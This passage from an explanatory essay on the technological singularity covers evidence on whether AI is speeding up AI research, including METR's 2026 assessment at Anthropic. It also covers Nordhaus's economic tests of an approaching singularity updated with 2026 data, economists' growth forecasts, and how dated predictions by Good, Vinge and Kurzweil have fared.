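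A middle assumption, common in economics, is that labour and computing power contribute equally and are partly interchangeable. Research output is then proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of computing power. With a fixed stock of chips, a hundred times as many researchers would produce only ten times as much research. A ratio calculated for all research inputs together would have to exceed 2, rather than 1, before extra AI labour alone could make progress accelerate. Part of Epoch's range exceeds 2. Davidson and Houlden's estimate is for labour alone, so it needs no such adjustment.

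### Physical delays

George Hotz, an engineer whose company makes driver-assistance devices, raises a more practical objection in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026). He argues that building hardware involves delays that greater intelligence can't remove. Suppliers send the wrong part, components fail after twenty minutes, and a boat from China takes three weeks. A chip takes about three months to make, and he says people are "barely in the loop", so replacing them would save little time.

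This is a good objection to a sudden explosion in hardware. If designing a chip takes a year and making it takes three months, AI that designed chips instantly would make new generations arrive only five times as fast. The objection applies less to software, which developers can improve on the chips they already have. But training a leading model also takes about three months, which developers can shorten but not eliminate.

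Ord shows why such delays matter. He calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time. In an example he takes from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers run on chips whose speed they keep doubling. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year because the researchers think twice as fast, and the next takes six months. If this pattern continued, speed would become infinite after four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, there are only five doublings in those four years, and speed rises 32-fold. It then keeps doubling every three months, which is very fast but only exponential growth.

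More generally, Ord proves that growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if the time each generation takes shrinks fast enough for the total to be finite, and the improvements add up without limit. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, larger improvements cannot make up for it. He considers such a minimum very likely, and describes a plausible course in which AI progress speeds up as machines replace people, settles into faster exponential growth and finally levels off. Delays like Hotz's would rule out a mathematical singularity but could still allow several years of extremely rapid change.

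### One project or the whole economy

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether an intelligence explosion would happen in one place or across the world. Yudkowsky thought a single project could build an AI that improved itself so quickly that it overtook everyone else combined. He pointed out that human brains are only about three times as large as those of chimpanzees and have a similar design, yet only humans have gone to the Moon. He thought a few insights into the design of minds might bring a similarly large advantage.

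Hanson replied that people owe most of that advantage to culture, which lets them build on what millions of others have learned. He expected AI to need many separate tools and a lot of knowledge, which no isolated project could produce faster than the rest of the world. Farming and industry sped up growth greatly, but the first farmers and manufacturers did not take over the world, because others copied and traded with them. He therefore expected AI to speed up growth across a wide economy of competing firms.

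Their disagreement depends on how easily improvements spread. Suppose a rival is six months behind the leading company. If both speed up tenfold and the rival stays six months behind, the gap grows to five years' worth of progress at the old pace. Ord warns that self-improvement could produce a single winner in this way. The gap may shrink if the leader's methods leak or rivals can buy access to its models.

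AI development has so far matched parts of both views. Several companies compete at the frontier with thousands of researchers and enormous data centres, which is unlike a breakthrough by one small project. But the automation of AI research is happening inside a handful of firms, not across the economy, and those firms keep some of their best models to themselves. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect a software explosion to concentrate power in the owners of chips and algorithms, probably in the United States. An explosion that needed new factories would involve more countries, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

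### How much AI research AI now does

AI companies publish several measures of automation. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI does with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent, and Stan reports that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Chan and colleagues report that by September 2026 OpenAI's systems were routinely completing research tasks that would take its staff days. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. The company adds that it does not yet have an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without people.

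A team can produce eight times as much code without doing research eight times as fast. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, uses the example of engineers who used to spend half their time writing code and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If every project needs both in fixed proportions, AI that wrote code instantly would let them finish only twice as many projects, with twice as much code.

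Since the amount of code rose eightfold, at least one of those assumptions must be wrong. AI may have sped up the other work too, or engineers may now write code they once would have thought not worth writing. If the square-root assumption described above is applied to coding and other work instead of labour and chips, eight times as much code would make research about 2.8 times as fast. The true figure could be much lower if most of the extra code has little value.

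Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are unreliable. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced software developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had made them 19 per cent slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial showed that people can be wrong even about whether a tool helps them.

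### How much faster AI is improving

The most direct evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They examined test scores for released and unreleased models, computing use and staff numbers, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

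The result is less certain than the interval suggests. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analyses of the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. The tests also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers.

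The cause of the measured speed-up is a matter of judgement. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI adds about 0.7 times the old pace and other causes add about 0.2 times. METR thinks the other causes mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. Epoch's index had already begun rising faster in 2024, when AI did little of the research, so a faster trend does not by itself show that AI caused it.

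Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that the publicly released models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Continued acceleration appears when the unreleased models are included. METR also observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

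Some people who follow the subject closely were surprised. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July, although METR agreed with Anthropic that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

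Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of progress requires a much larger increase in researchers' speed. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her estimate has three stages:

- Progress comes from both more training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to account for most of the doubling.
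- Improving algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the increase in labour must be the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace now requires roughly ten times the labour.

Anthropic staff informally estimated a 12-fold increase, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her tenfold figure. But her figure depends heavily on assuming that labour and computing power matter equally. Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would take about 4.3 times the labour if labour accounted for three quarters of research output instead of half, and 81 times if it accounted for one quarter. The tenfold figure is therefore calculated from an assumed model rather than measured, and the staff's estimate adds little support because people judge their own speed-up poorly.

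If the figure is right, ten times the labour has only doubled the pace, which is also evidence of strong bottlenecks. An explosion would require later improvements to increase AI labour fast enough to overcome both those bottlenecks and the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two views of the use of AI in AI research. Some observers see it as the start of Good's feedback loop. Others compare it to earlier tools, such as spreadsheets and modern programming languages, which made people more productive without setting off runaway acceleration. Over a year, a tool that doubled the pace of research once and then stopped improving would produce much the same average pace as the start of an explosion.

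Researchers could distinguish the two by checking whether progress keeps speeding up as AI improves, after allowing for growth in computing power and staff. Ord suggests that AI companies should also have to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. A steady fall in those times would be a sign that the feedback loop was speeding up. If they stopped falling, any further acceleration would have to come from larger improvements in each generation.

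## Economic tests of an approaching singularity

If technology were about to transform human life, output, wages and investment should eventually change too. Governments have recorded all three for decades, so anyone can check the claim against them. The simplest test compares predicted growth with actual growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *kurzweilomics revisited* works out from Kurzweil's writing that the US economy should have grown by at least 3.5 per cent a year from about 2002. Between then and 2024, it grew faster than that only in 2004, as the housing bubble began, and in 2021, as the country recovered from the pandemic.

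That result counts against Kurzweil's timing, but not against someone who expects growth to take off later. The economist William Nordhaus, who had earlier measured the falling cost of computing, looked for signs that would appear before a singularity. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) models an economy heading for one and compares its predicted statistics with those of the United States. It treats the singularity as reached once economic growth passes 20 per cent a year, a rate at which output doubles in less than four years.

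### Elasticity of substitution

Cheap computing alone does not make a whole economy grow quickly, because production also takes labour, energy and materials. A taxi firm that buys better navigation software still needs a driver in every car, so it soon gains little from further improvements. Software that can drive the car is different, because the firm can buy it instead of hiring a driver.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose computing becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour. If firms respond by using 1 per cent more computing per worker, the elasticity is 1, and computing's share of their costs stays the same. If they use 1.25 per cent more, the elasticity is 1.25 and the share rises. If they use 0.5 per cent more, the elasticity is 0.5 and the share falls.

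In Nordhaus's model, firms produce output (Y) from information capital (K), such as computers and software, and labour, which stands for every other input. The quality of the capital improves at a constant rate, h. If labour is constant, then:

growth of Y = α × (h + growth of K)

Here α is capital's share of income. People invest a fixed fraction of output in new capital, so if α stays the same, K eventually grows as fast as Y. Calling that common rate g gives g = α(h + g), and therefore:

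g = αh / (1 − α)

With h at 10 per cent a year, growth settles at 5 per cent if capital receives a third of income, 10 per cent if it receives half, and 90 per cent if it receives nine tenths. If the elasticity is exactly 1, capital's share α stays constant and growth is steady. If it is below 1, α shrinks towards zero, and so does growth per worker. If it is above 1, α rises towards 1, the denominator approaches zero, and growth has no upper limit. In that case, the output of computers pays for more and better computers, and a shortage of workers no longer limits growth.

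Nordhaus simulated this economy with constant labour, capital that improved by 10 per cent a year, and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth exceeded the top of his chart after about 70 years. It took that long because the elasticity was only slightly above 1. At 1.25, quality-adjusted capital per worker has to rise 32-fold to double the ratio of capital's income to labour's. Raising capital's share from a third of income to four fifths takes three doublings, or a rise of about 33,000-fold in quality-adjusted capital per worker. In the simulation, growth passed 20 per cent a year roughly when capital's share passed 80 per cent.

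Wages in this model also grow, four fifths as fast as output. By year 80 they are tripling every year, although workers receive a shrinking share of output.

The growth rate itself eventually rises by about 10 per cent a year, so output follows a double exponential. Because output never becomes infinite, Nordhaus had to choose a threshold for a singularity.

### The six tests

Nordhaus derived six signs of an approaching singularity from the model and looked for them in American data.

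| Sign | What the model implies | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Rises | Averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014 and was slightly slower after 1990 | Fail |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Rose by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year after 2000 | Pass |
| Price of capital goods relative to wages | Falls faster and faster | Fell 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 1.5% in 1990–2000 and 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Fail |
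| Capital per unit of output | Rises rapidly | Fell in all three periods | Fail |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Software rose from 0.7% in 1990 to 1.6% in 2012, but computers and similar equipment fell from 4.5% to 3.7% | Pass |
| Wage growth | Rises | 1.8% a year in 1960–1990, 2.0% in 1990–2000 and 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Fail |

The two trends that passed Nordhaus's tests were slow. If capital's share of income kept rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80 per cent around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock. Nordhaus called such projections primitive, and he did not know whether computers had caused the rise in capital's share. His figure for that share counts all income other than pay, including the return on housing and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment.

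His seventh test concerned consumer spending. If people spent a growing share of their money on whatever was getting cheaper fastest, the fast-improving industries would come to dominate the economy. He compared prices and spending for up to 89 kinds of goods and services from 1929 onwards and found that spending tended to shift slightly away from whatever was getting cheaper fastest. The effect lowered growth in consumption by about 0.1 per cent a year, so this test failed too.

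Nordhaus's 2017 revision of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* corrected the theory behind that test. Shifts in consumer spending cannot produce unlimited growth, because total consumption can never grow faster than the fastest-improving industry. The revision also dropped the tests of capital prices and wages and added two others. One directly tested whether the elasticity between capital and labour exceeds 1, but Nordhaus found it too close to 1 to tell. The other tested whether badly measured prices were hiding a boom. If they were, industries that use information technology should have shown rapid productivity gains, and in general they had not. Of the six tests in the revision, two passed weakly and four gave negative or ambiguous results. The revision still put the singularity about a century or more away.

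Nordhaus (2021) is the version that was eventually published in a journal. Its introduction, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reproduces, calls the conclusion "tentative" and offers the tests as an early warning system. The capital stock spreadsheet in Nordhaus's *Data and Code for* (2021) was last changed in June 2014, so the published paper could not have detected any effect of modern AI on investment.

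His case that mismeasurement is small also needs correcting. In 2015 he estimated that consumers' spending on information technology was about 2.5 per cent of GDP. He wrote that if statisticians were missing productivity growth of 10 per cent a year in those products, they would understate growth in the whole economy by 0.025 per cent a year. But 10 per cent of 2.5 per cent is 0.25 per cent. He also valued people's free use of the internet at $135 billion a year, but the hours and wages he assumed give about $400 billion. Together, the corrected figures would add about 0.36 percentage points a year to growth. That is far too little to hide a singularity, but it is more than a quarter of the productivity growth he measured.

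### Hanson's reply

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Robin Hanson, who had debated the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky, titled his response *Failed Singularity Model*. He pointed out that four of the model's six predictions had the wrong sign, and that the best estimates put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1, whereas the model requires it to be above 1. Hanson thought Nordhaus's paper set a good standard, but noted that its model was "far from the only possible economic model of a singularity" and asked whether anyone could find a simple one that fitted the data better.

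If a model's predictions fail, either a singularity is not approaching or it would not happen in the way the model describes. Nordhaus's model leaves out recursive self-improvement, the mechanism that most singularitarians now rely on. Computers in the model improve by 10 per cent a year for ever, however capable they become. Hanson observed that the model's growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. An intelligence explosion could begin in a few laboratories without first raising capital's share of income across the country.

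Economists have models with that feedback. In one that Nordhaus describes, researchers add to knowledge in proportion to total output raised to a power β, and knowledge in turn raises output. With a constant workforce, the model reduces to dx/dt = kxⁿ, and if β exceeds 1, output reaches infinity at a finite date. Nordhaus wrote that economists had not taken this seriously, because productivity growth had not accelerated and because the model assumes no diminishing returns to research, whereas measured research productivity has fallen.

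The economist David Roodman instead fitted a curve to total output, without modelling how firms choose their inputs. His model allows for random shocks. In a forum discussion comparing the two methods, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant thought Nordhaus relied on a small amount of recent data and on strong assumptions about how technology would change. The participant also doubted Roodman's projection, because growth had been slow for about 40 years, slow periods tend to persist, and past acceleration may have depended on a growing population.

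### The tests in 2026

American productivity no longer clearly fails the test for an approaching singularity. The slowdown that Nordhaus found has ended, but productivity is not yet growing unusually fast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that output per hour outside farming grew by 2.3 per cent a year between late 2019 and the third quarter of 2026, faster than the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the 2.2 per cent average since 1947.

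In the latest quarter, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent, the highest since 2020, but over the whole year it rose by 2.4 per cent. The preliminary estimates were 3.6 per cent for the quarter and, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, 2.1 per cent for the year. The quarterly figure changed by more than a percentage point between the two releases, so it is poor evidence of a turning point.

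Capital's share of income now passes its test more clearly. Workers received 52.7 per cent of output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, which leaves 47.3 per cent for capital in Nordhaus's broad sense. At his rate of 0.47 points a year, capital's share would still take about 70 more years to reach 80 per cent, so his projected date hardly changes. The record also does not show that AI is responsible for the increase. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7 per cent in a year, but weaker competition or strong demand can also raise profits.

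The wage test is still not met. Pay has lagged behind productivity, as the headline of Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) indicates. Adjusted for consumer prices, hourly compensation rose by only 0.7 per cent over the year, less than a third as fast as productivity. Nordhaus adjusted pay for the prices of what firms produce, so his figures are not exactly comparable. In his simulation, workers lose ground relative to capital, as they are doing now, but their wages grow faster and faster.

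Investment in computing has changed most. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 per cent of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 per cent of its growth. Much of the equipment was imported, so the figure overstates the gain to American production.

A boom like this barely moves Nordhaus's measure, the share of information capital in the total capital stock, because computers lose their value so quickly. Suppose firms invest 4 per cent of GDP in such capital every year, it loses a quarter of its value annually, and the economy grows by 5 per cent a year in money terms. The stock then settles at about 13 per cent of a year's GDP. Since all private capital is worth more than two years' GDP, information capital would make up only about 6 per cent of it, little more than in 2012. The measure also understates what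 computers contribute, because a machine that lasts four years has to earn back its cost much faster than a building does.

The other two tests, of capital prices and capital per unit of output, cover houses, vehicles and factories as well as computers, so data centres would have to become a far larger part of the economy to reverse either result.

### Whether AI's abilities reach the economy

AI systems improved greatly between 2019 and 2026, while American productivity growth only returned to its long-run average. This may be partly because a large gain in one task often becomes a small gain in the final product. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, without a matching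 rise in downloads.

The bottleneck that Kwa described in AI research could explain a gap of that size. If writing code were 36 per cent of the work behind a release, and AI made it 2.8 times as fast without speeding up anything else, programmers would finish about 30 per cent more releases. The number of releases does not measure improvements in quality, but the flat downloads suggest that users did not find the extra software especially valuable.

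Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect such delays across the economy. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. Electricity is a precedent for slow adoption. Power stations opened in the 1880s, but American factories saw their main productivity gains only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned buildings and work around electric motors.

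That precedent is weaker if AI can do the reorganising. Factory owners had to learn how to use electric motors, whereas a capable enough AI could plan its own introduction or run a new company with no old habits to change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume it ends in superintelligence. Their argument is strongest for work that depends on trust, regulation or physical equipment, where better plans remove only part of the delay.

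The Australian economist John Quiggin concentrates on demand. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) reprints his 2005 review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* as an answer to current forecasts of rapid growth. He thought in 2005 that progress outside computing had become very slow. Anyone could download shelves of books in minutes, but his copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach him from America, about as long as a book had taken in his great-grandfather's day.

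Quiggin (2005), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, explained that as computation gets cheaper, it takes up a growing share of the economy if the elasticity of demand is above 1, and a shrinking share if it is below 1. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given AI ability falls 13-fold a year. After a year at that rate, with an elasticity of 1, people use 13 times as much and spend the same. With 1.25, they use about 25 times as much and spend nearly twice as much. With 0.8, they use about eight times as much and spend 40 per cent less.

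In November 2026, Quiggin returned to the question in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026). He wrote that the elasticity had been so close to 1 for decades that information technology's share of the economy had stayed broadly constant. He thought superintelligent agents might grow until they took over the economy, or AI might transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others largely unchanged. In the second case, investors would lose most of the money they had put into data centres. He found that case slightly more plausible, citing a chart on which spending on AI use had stopped rising, but added that nobody could be sure.

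Flat spending over a few months is limited evidence. Demand for AI depends on what it can do as well as on its price, so demand could jump when a new model can do a job that no earlier one could. Past elasticities were measured for computers that people had to operate, and demand for a system that replaces the operator may be very different.

### How fast economists think growth could be

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has a model that predicts growth somewhere between an explosion and the usual rate. In *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), the Chinese translation of an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, he treats production as a chain of tasks whose weakest links limit output. Machines improve quickly at the tasks they can do, but the tasks that still need people slow overall growth. US output per head has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Jones thinks growth could exceed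 5 per cent if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links, but he expects that to take decades. He has since gone on leave to work for Anthropic, which contacted him after he had finished the article.

A small example shows how weak links delay growth without preventing it. Suppose all tasks matter equally, the elasticity of substitution between them is one half, and machines do every automated task at no cost. Workers move to the tasks that remain. Automating half of all tasks then raises output fourfold, and automating nine tenths raises it a hundredfold. The fourfold rise, spread over 30 years, adds a little under 5 per cent a year. If automation then stops, the extra growth stops too, because people's work on the remaining tasks limits output until every task is automated.

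The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas reach a similar range in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). They accept that AI's capabilities are already exploding, but they call growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline. People in the AI industry have forecast much more. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested 10 to 15 per cent, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner 30 per cent or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 per cent a year.

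These forecasts would soon be easy to tell apart. Over 15 years, an economy would almost double at 4.5 per cent annual growth, become nearly six times as large at 12.5 per cent, and become about 51 times as large at 30 per cent. According to Moll and Imas, Anthropic's economic model produces double-digit growth only in a scenario labelled extreme.

More discussion has not brought economists and technologists together. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that they stay far apart even when they have incentives to find common ground, and suggests that the cause may be their starting assumptions more than their views on AI. Economists begin from a growth rate that barely changed through electrification, computers and the internet. Technologists tend to begin from a machine that can do any job, and so has no weak links. Steady past growth is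 good evidence about technologies that left some work for people, but it cannot show what would happen if a technology left none.

### Superintelligence before any sign in GDP

Superintelligence could arrive before national accounts showed any sign of it, because they mainly record what people produce for sale. A company that built a superintelligence and kept it for internal research would at first add little to GDP beyond its spending on staff, chips and electricity. Official figures are also published late. The revised productivity estimate for the quarter ending in September 2026 came out ten weeks later, and a software explosion might make a great deal of progress in that time. But a singularity that transforms human life would be harder to miss, since people would be making, buying or losing different things.

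Statisticians could miss some effects of AI even if it is widely used. Suppose consumers spend 1 per cent of their money on AI, and the amount of AI they get for it rises 13-fold in a year. If fully measured, this increase would add about 2.6 percentage points to consumption growth. If statisticians treated the new service as no better than the old one, they would record no gain.

Nordhaus thought the economy would "flash warning signals" long before capital took nearly all income, leaving people time to prepare. In his simulation, capital's share does climb for decades before growth passes 20 per cent, but he held the elasticity constant. If AI changed from a tool that workers use into a replacement for them, the elasticity could jump within a few years, and earlier figures would not have predicted it. His 2017 revision gives the example of an aircraft's crew. Cutting it from two pilots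 to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting it from one to none, as with a drone, raises output per pilot without limit.

Imas, who now works at Google DeepMind, and his colleagues Andrew Koh and Shane Legg try to identify the thresholds at which such jumps would happen. In *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026), they distinguish AI agents' competence at individual skills from their ability to work together, which most tests do not measure. Imas writes that agents' abilities have grown exponentially while the broader economy seems almost unchanged, and that the visible transformation may come from better coordination. He expects the effects to appear in wages before they appear in employment or market structure. Average pay could hide an early change, since wages might collapse in occupations that AI can take over completely and rise in those that still require a person.

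## Dated predictions and what would refute them

Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century, but nobody built one. One miss does not show that he was unreasonable, because he claimed only a probability above one half, and an event with a 60 per cent chance fails to happen four times in ten. The miss does favour his more cautious contemporaries. Someone who put the chance at 10 per cent gave a 90 per cent probability to what happened, more than 1.8 times as much as Good did.

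In *Technological Singularity*, a slightly changed version of his NASA paper, Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived "before 2005 or after 2030", which leaves four years for his prediction to come true. He named the years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years. A forecast of "within thirty years" never reaches its deadline if people keep repeating it.

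The event is defined less precisely than the window. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, notes for a later talk, Vinge (2007) described creatures that surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension". By that standard, an AI system that outdoes every mathematician but writes mediocre novels doesn't count. Vinge died in 2024, so he can't clarify how to judge borderline cases.

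Since 1999, Kurzweil has predicted that AI will reach human level by 2029. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes a version of this prediction in which AI will by then be able to "do everything that any human being can do". Read literally, that version would be false if even one person could do something that no AI could.

Ray Kurzweil has also accepted a clearer test. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, judges hold typed conversations with a machine and with people, and try to tell which is which. The rules of the bet require three judges to interview each candidate for two hours each. AI models have passed much shorter tests, but those do not settle the bet.

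Accounts of Kurzweil's prediction for 2045 disagree about how much human intelligence will increase. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying that people will by then have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. In September 2026, ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that he was keeping to that date, but it gave the increase as a millionfold. The two figures differ by a factor of a thousand, and there is no agreed way to measure either.

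### How raters graded Kurzweil

Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described life in 2009 in detail. In early 2010 he counted 108 predictions in it and judged 102 of them correct or "essentially correct". By October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong.

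Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought other people should grade the book's predictions for 2009. He split them into 172 statements and recruited volunteers from the web forums Less Wrong and Reddit. According to *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details*, 18 people offered to help and nine supplied grades. They marked each statement as true, weakly true, weakly false or false, or said they could not decide. A second group, from the volunteering site Youtopia, did the same. The table uses the results from *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) and combines true with weakly true, and false with weakly false.

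| Raters | Statements | Right | Wrong | Partly right or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% | 2% | 12% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% | 57% | 13% |

Kurzweil's leniency about dates explains little of the gap. Without the predictions he marked "essentially correct", which he expected to come true within a few years, his October score would still be 78 per cent. His interpretation of ordinary words explains more. He marked "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" as correct because he counted cameras and music players as portable computers. He marked the claim that people typically have a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies as essentially correct, partly because one processor chip can contain several cores.

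The score also depends on how a rater divides the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. Counting them separately gives a score of 50 per cent, even though the only interesting prediction was wrong.

John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) that many of Kurzweil's predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". His main example is Kurzweil's 2005 claim to an audience that computers would disappear by 2010. Taken literally, the claim was wrong. Kurzweil may have meant that small devices would take over many of the functions of computers, but smartphones and pocket computers were already on sale when he spoke.

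This criticism seems to go too far, judging by Armstrong's data. His volunteers gave a plain "true" or "false" in 59 per cent of their assessments and were undecided in just over 10 per cent. Most of the statements were therefore clear enough to test, and the loopholes appeared mostly when Kurzweil defended them afterwards. Armstrong called him "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment", because getting even 30 per cent right is far better than chance for such specific statements. It is hard to tell how much of the score was due to skill, since nobody knows how well other forecasters in 1999 would have done on the same questions.

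Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, from the same book, did worse. Volunteers judged about a quarter of them true or weakly true and half plainly false. The raters unanimously judged five predictions false, all about virtual reality or realistic contact at a distance, such as routine phone calls with three-dimensional images. The errors were therefore not spread evenly, so the low overall score is weaker evidence about his date for AI than it would otherwise be.

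In a film Kurzweil was making, a computer character fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would win their bet in that case, but argues that his own vision would be essentially correct, because Kapor thinks he is wrong by centuries. A success in 2033 would indeed fit Kurzweil's view better than Kapor's, but Kurzweil does not say how late a success would have to be to refute him. He had predicted a supercomputer of a certain speed for 2009 and excused its expected arrival in 2012. If three years is a fair allowance on a ten-year forecast, the same proportion would move the 2029 date to 2038 and the 2045 date, first published in 2005, to 2057.

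### Whether forecasters expect it in their own lifetimes

In 2007 Kevin Kelly proposed that people tend to predict wonderful technologies for just before they would otherwise die. He called this the Maes-Garreau law. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, had collected public predictions that people would copy their minds into computers. She found that the dates matched the years the forecasters would turn seventy, but nobody kept her data.

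The best-known singularity forecasters fit the pattern fairly well, though three famous people are a poor sample. Kurzweil turns 80 in 2028, a year before his date for human-level AI. Good turned 80 four years before the end of the twentieth century, his deadline, and Vinge would have turned 80 in 2024, within the period he predicted.

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a much larger sample of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, gathered by the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the forecaster would die for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those (22 per cent) gave a date within five years of the forecaster's estimated death.

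In *AI timeline predictions are we getting better*, Sotala also checked whether people expected AI within their lifetimes, assuming they would live to 80. Of 65 predictions, 31 fell within the forecaster's lifetime and 34 did not. When he kept only each person's earliest prediction, the figures were 19 and 27.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* also tests whether people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. If everyone did, a 30-year-old would expect to wait about 50 years and a 70-year-old about 10, so age and waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. The actual correlation was −0.017, close to zero. AI Impacts adds that the law might still hold for mind copying or the singularity, because people hope these would save them from death, whereas human-level AI alone would not.

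About a third of the dated predictions put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. The fifteen predictions that had failed by 2012 followed much the same pattern. This pattern is a reason to distrust a new forecast of "about twenty years", but it doesn't apply in the same way to Kurzweil, who has kept his date since 1999, so the wait has shrunk from thirty years to three.

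Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, but this was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as a list of who was an expert. Several people, including Kurzweil and Good, were counted as both experts and non-experts. When Armstrong redid the analysis, 54 per cent of the predictions by researchers working specifically on AGI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27 per cent for other AI researchers. This difference does not show who is better informed, because people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it.

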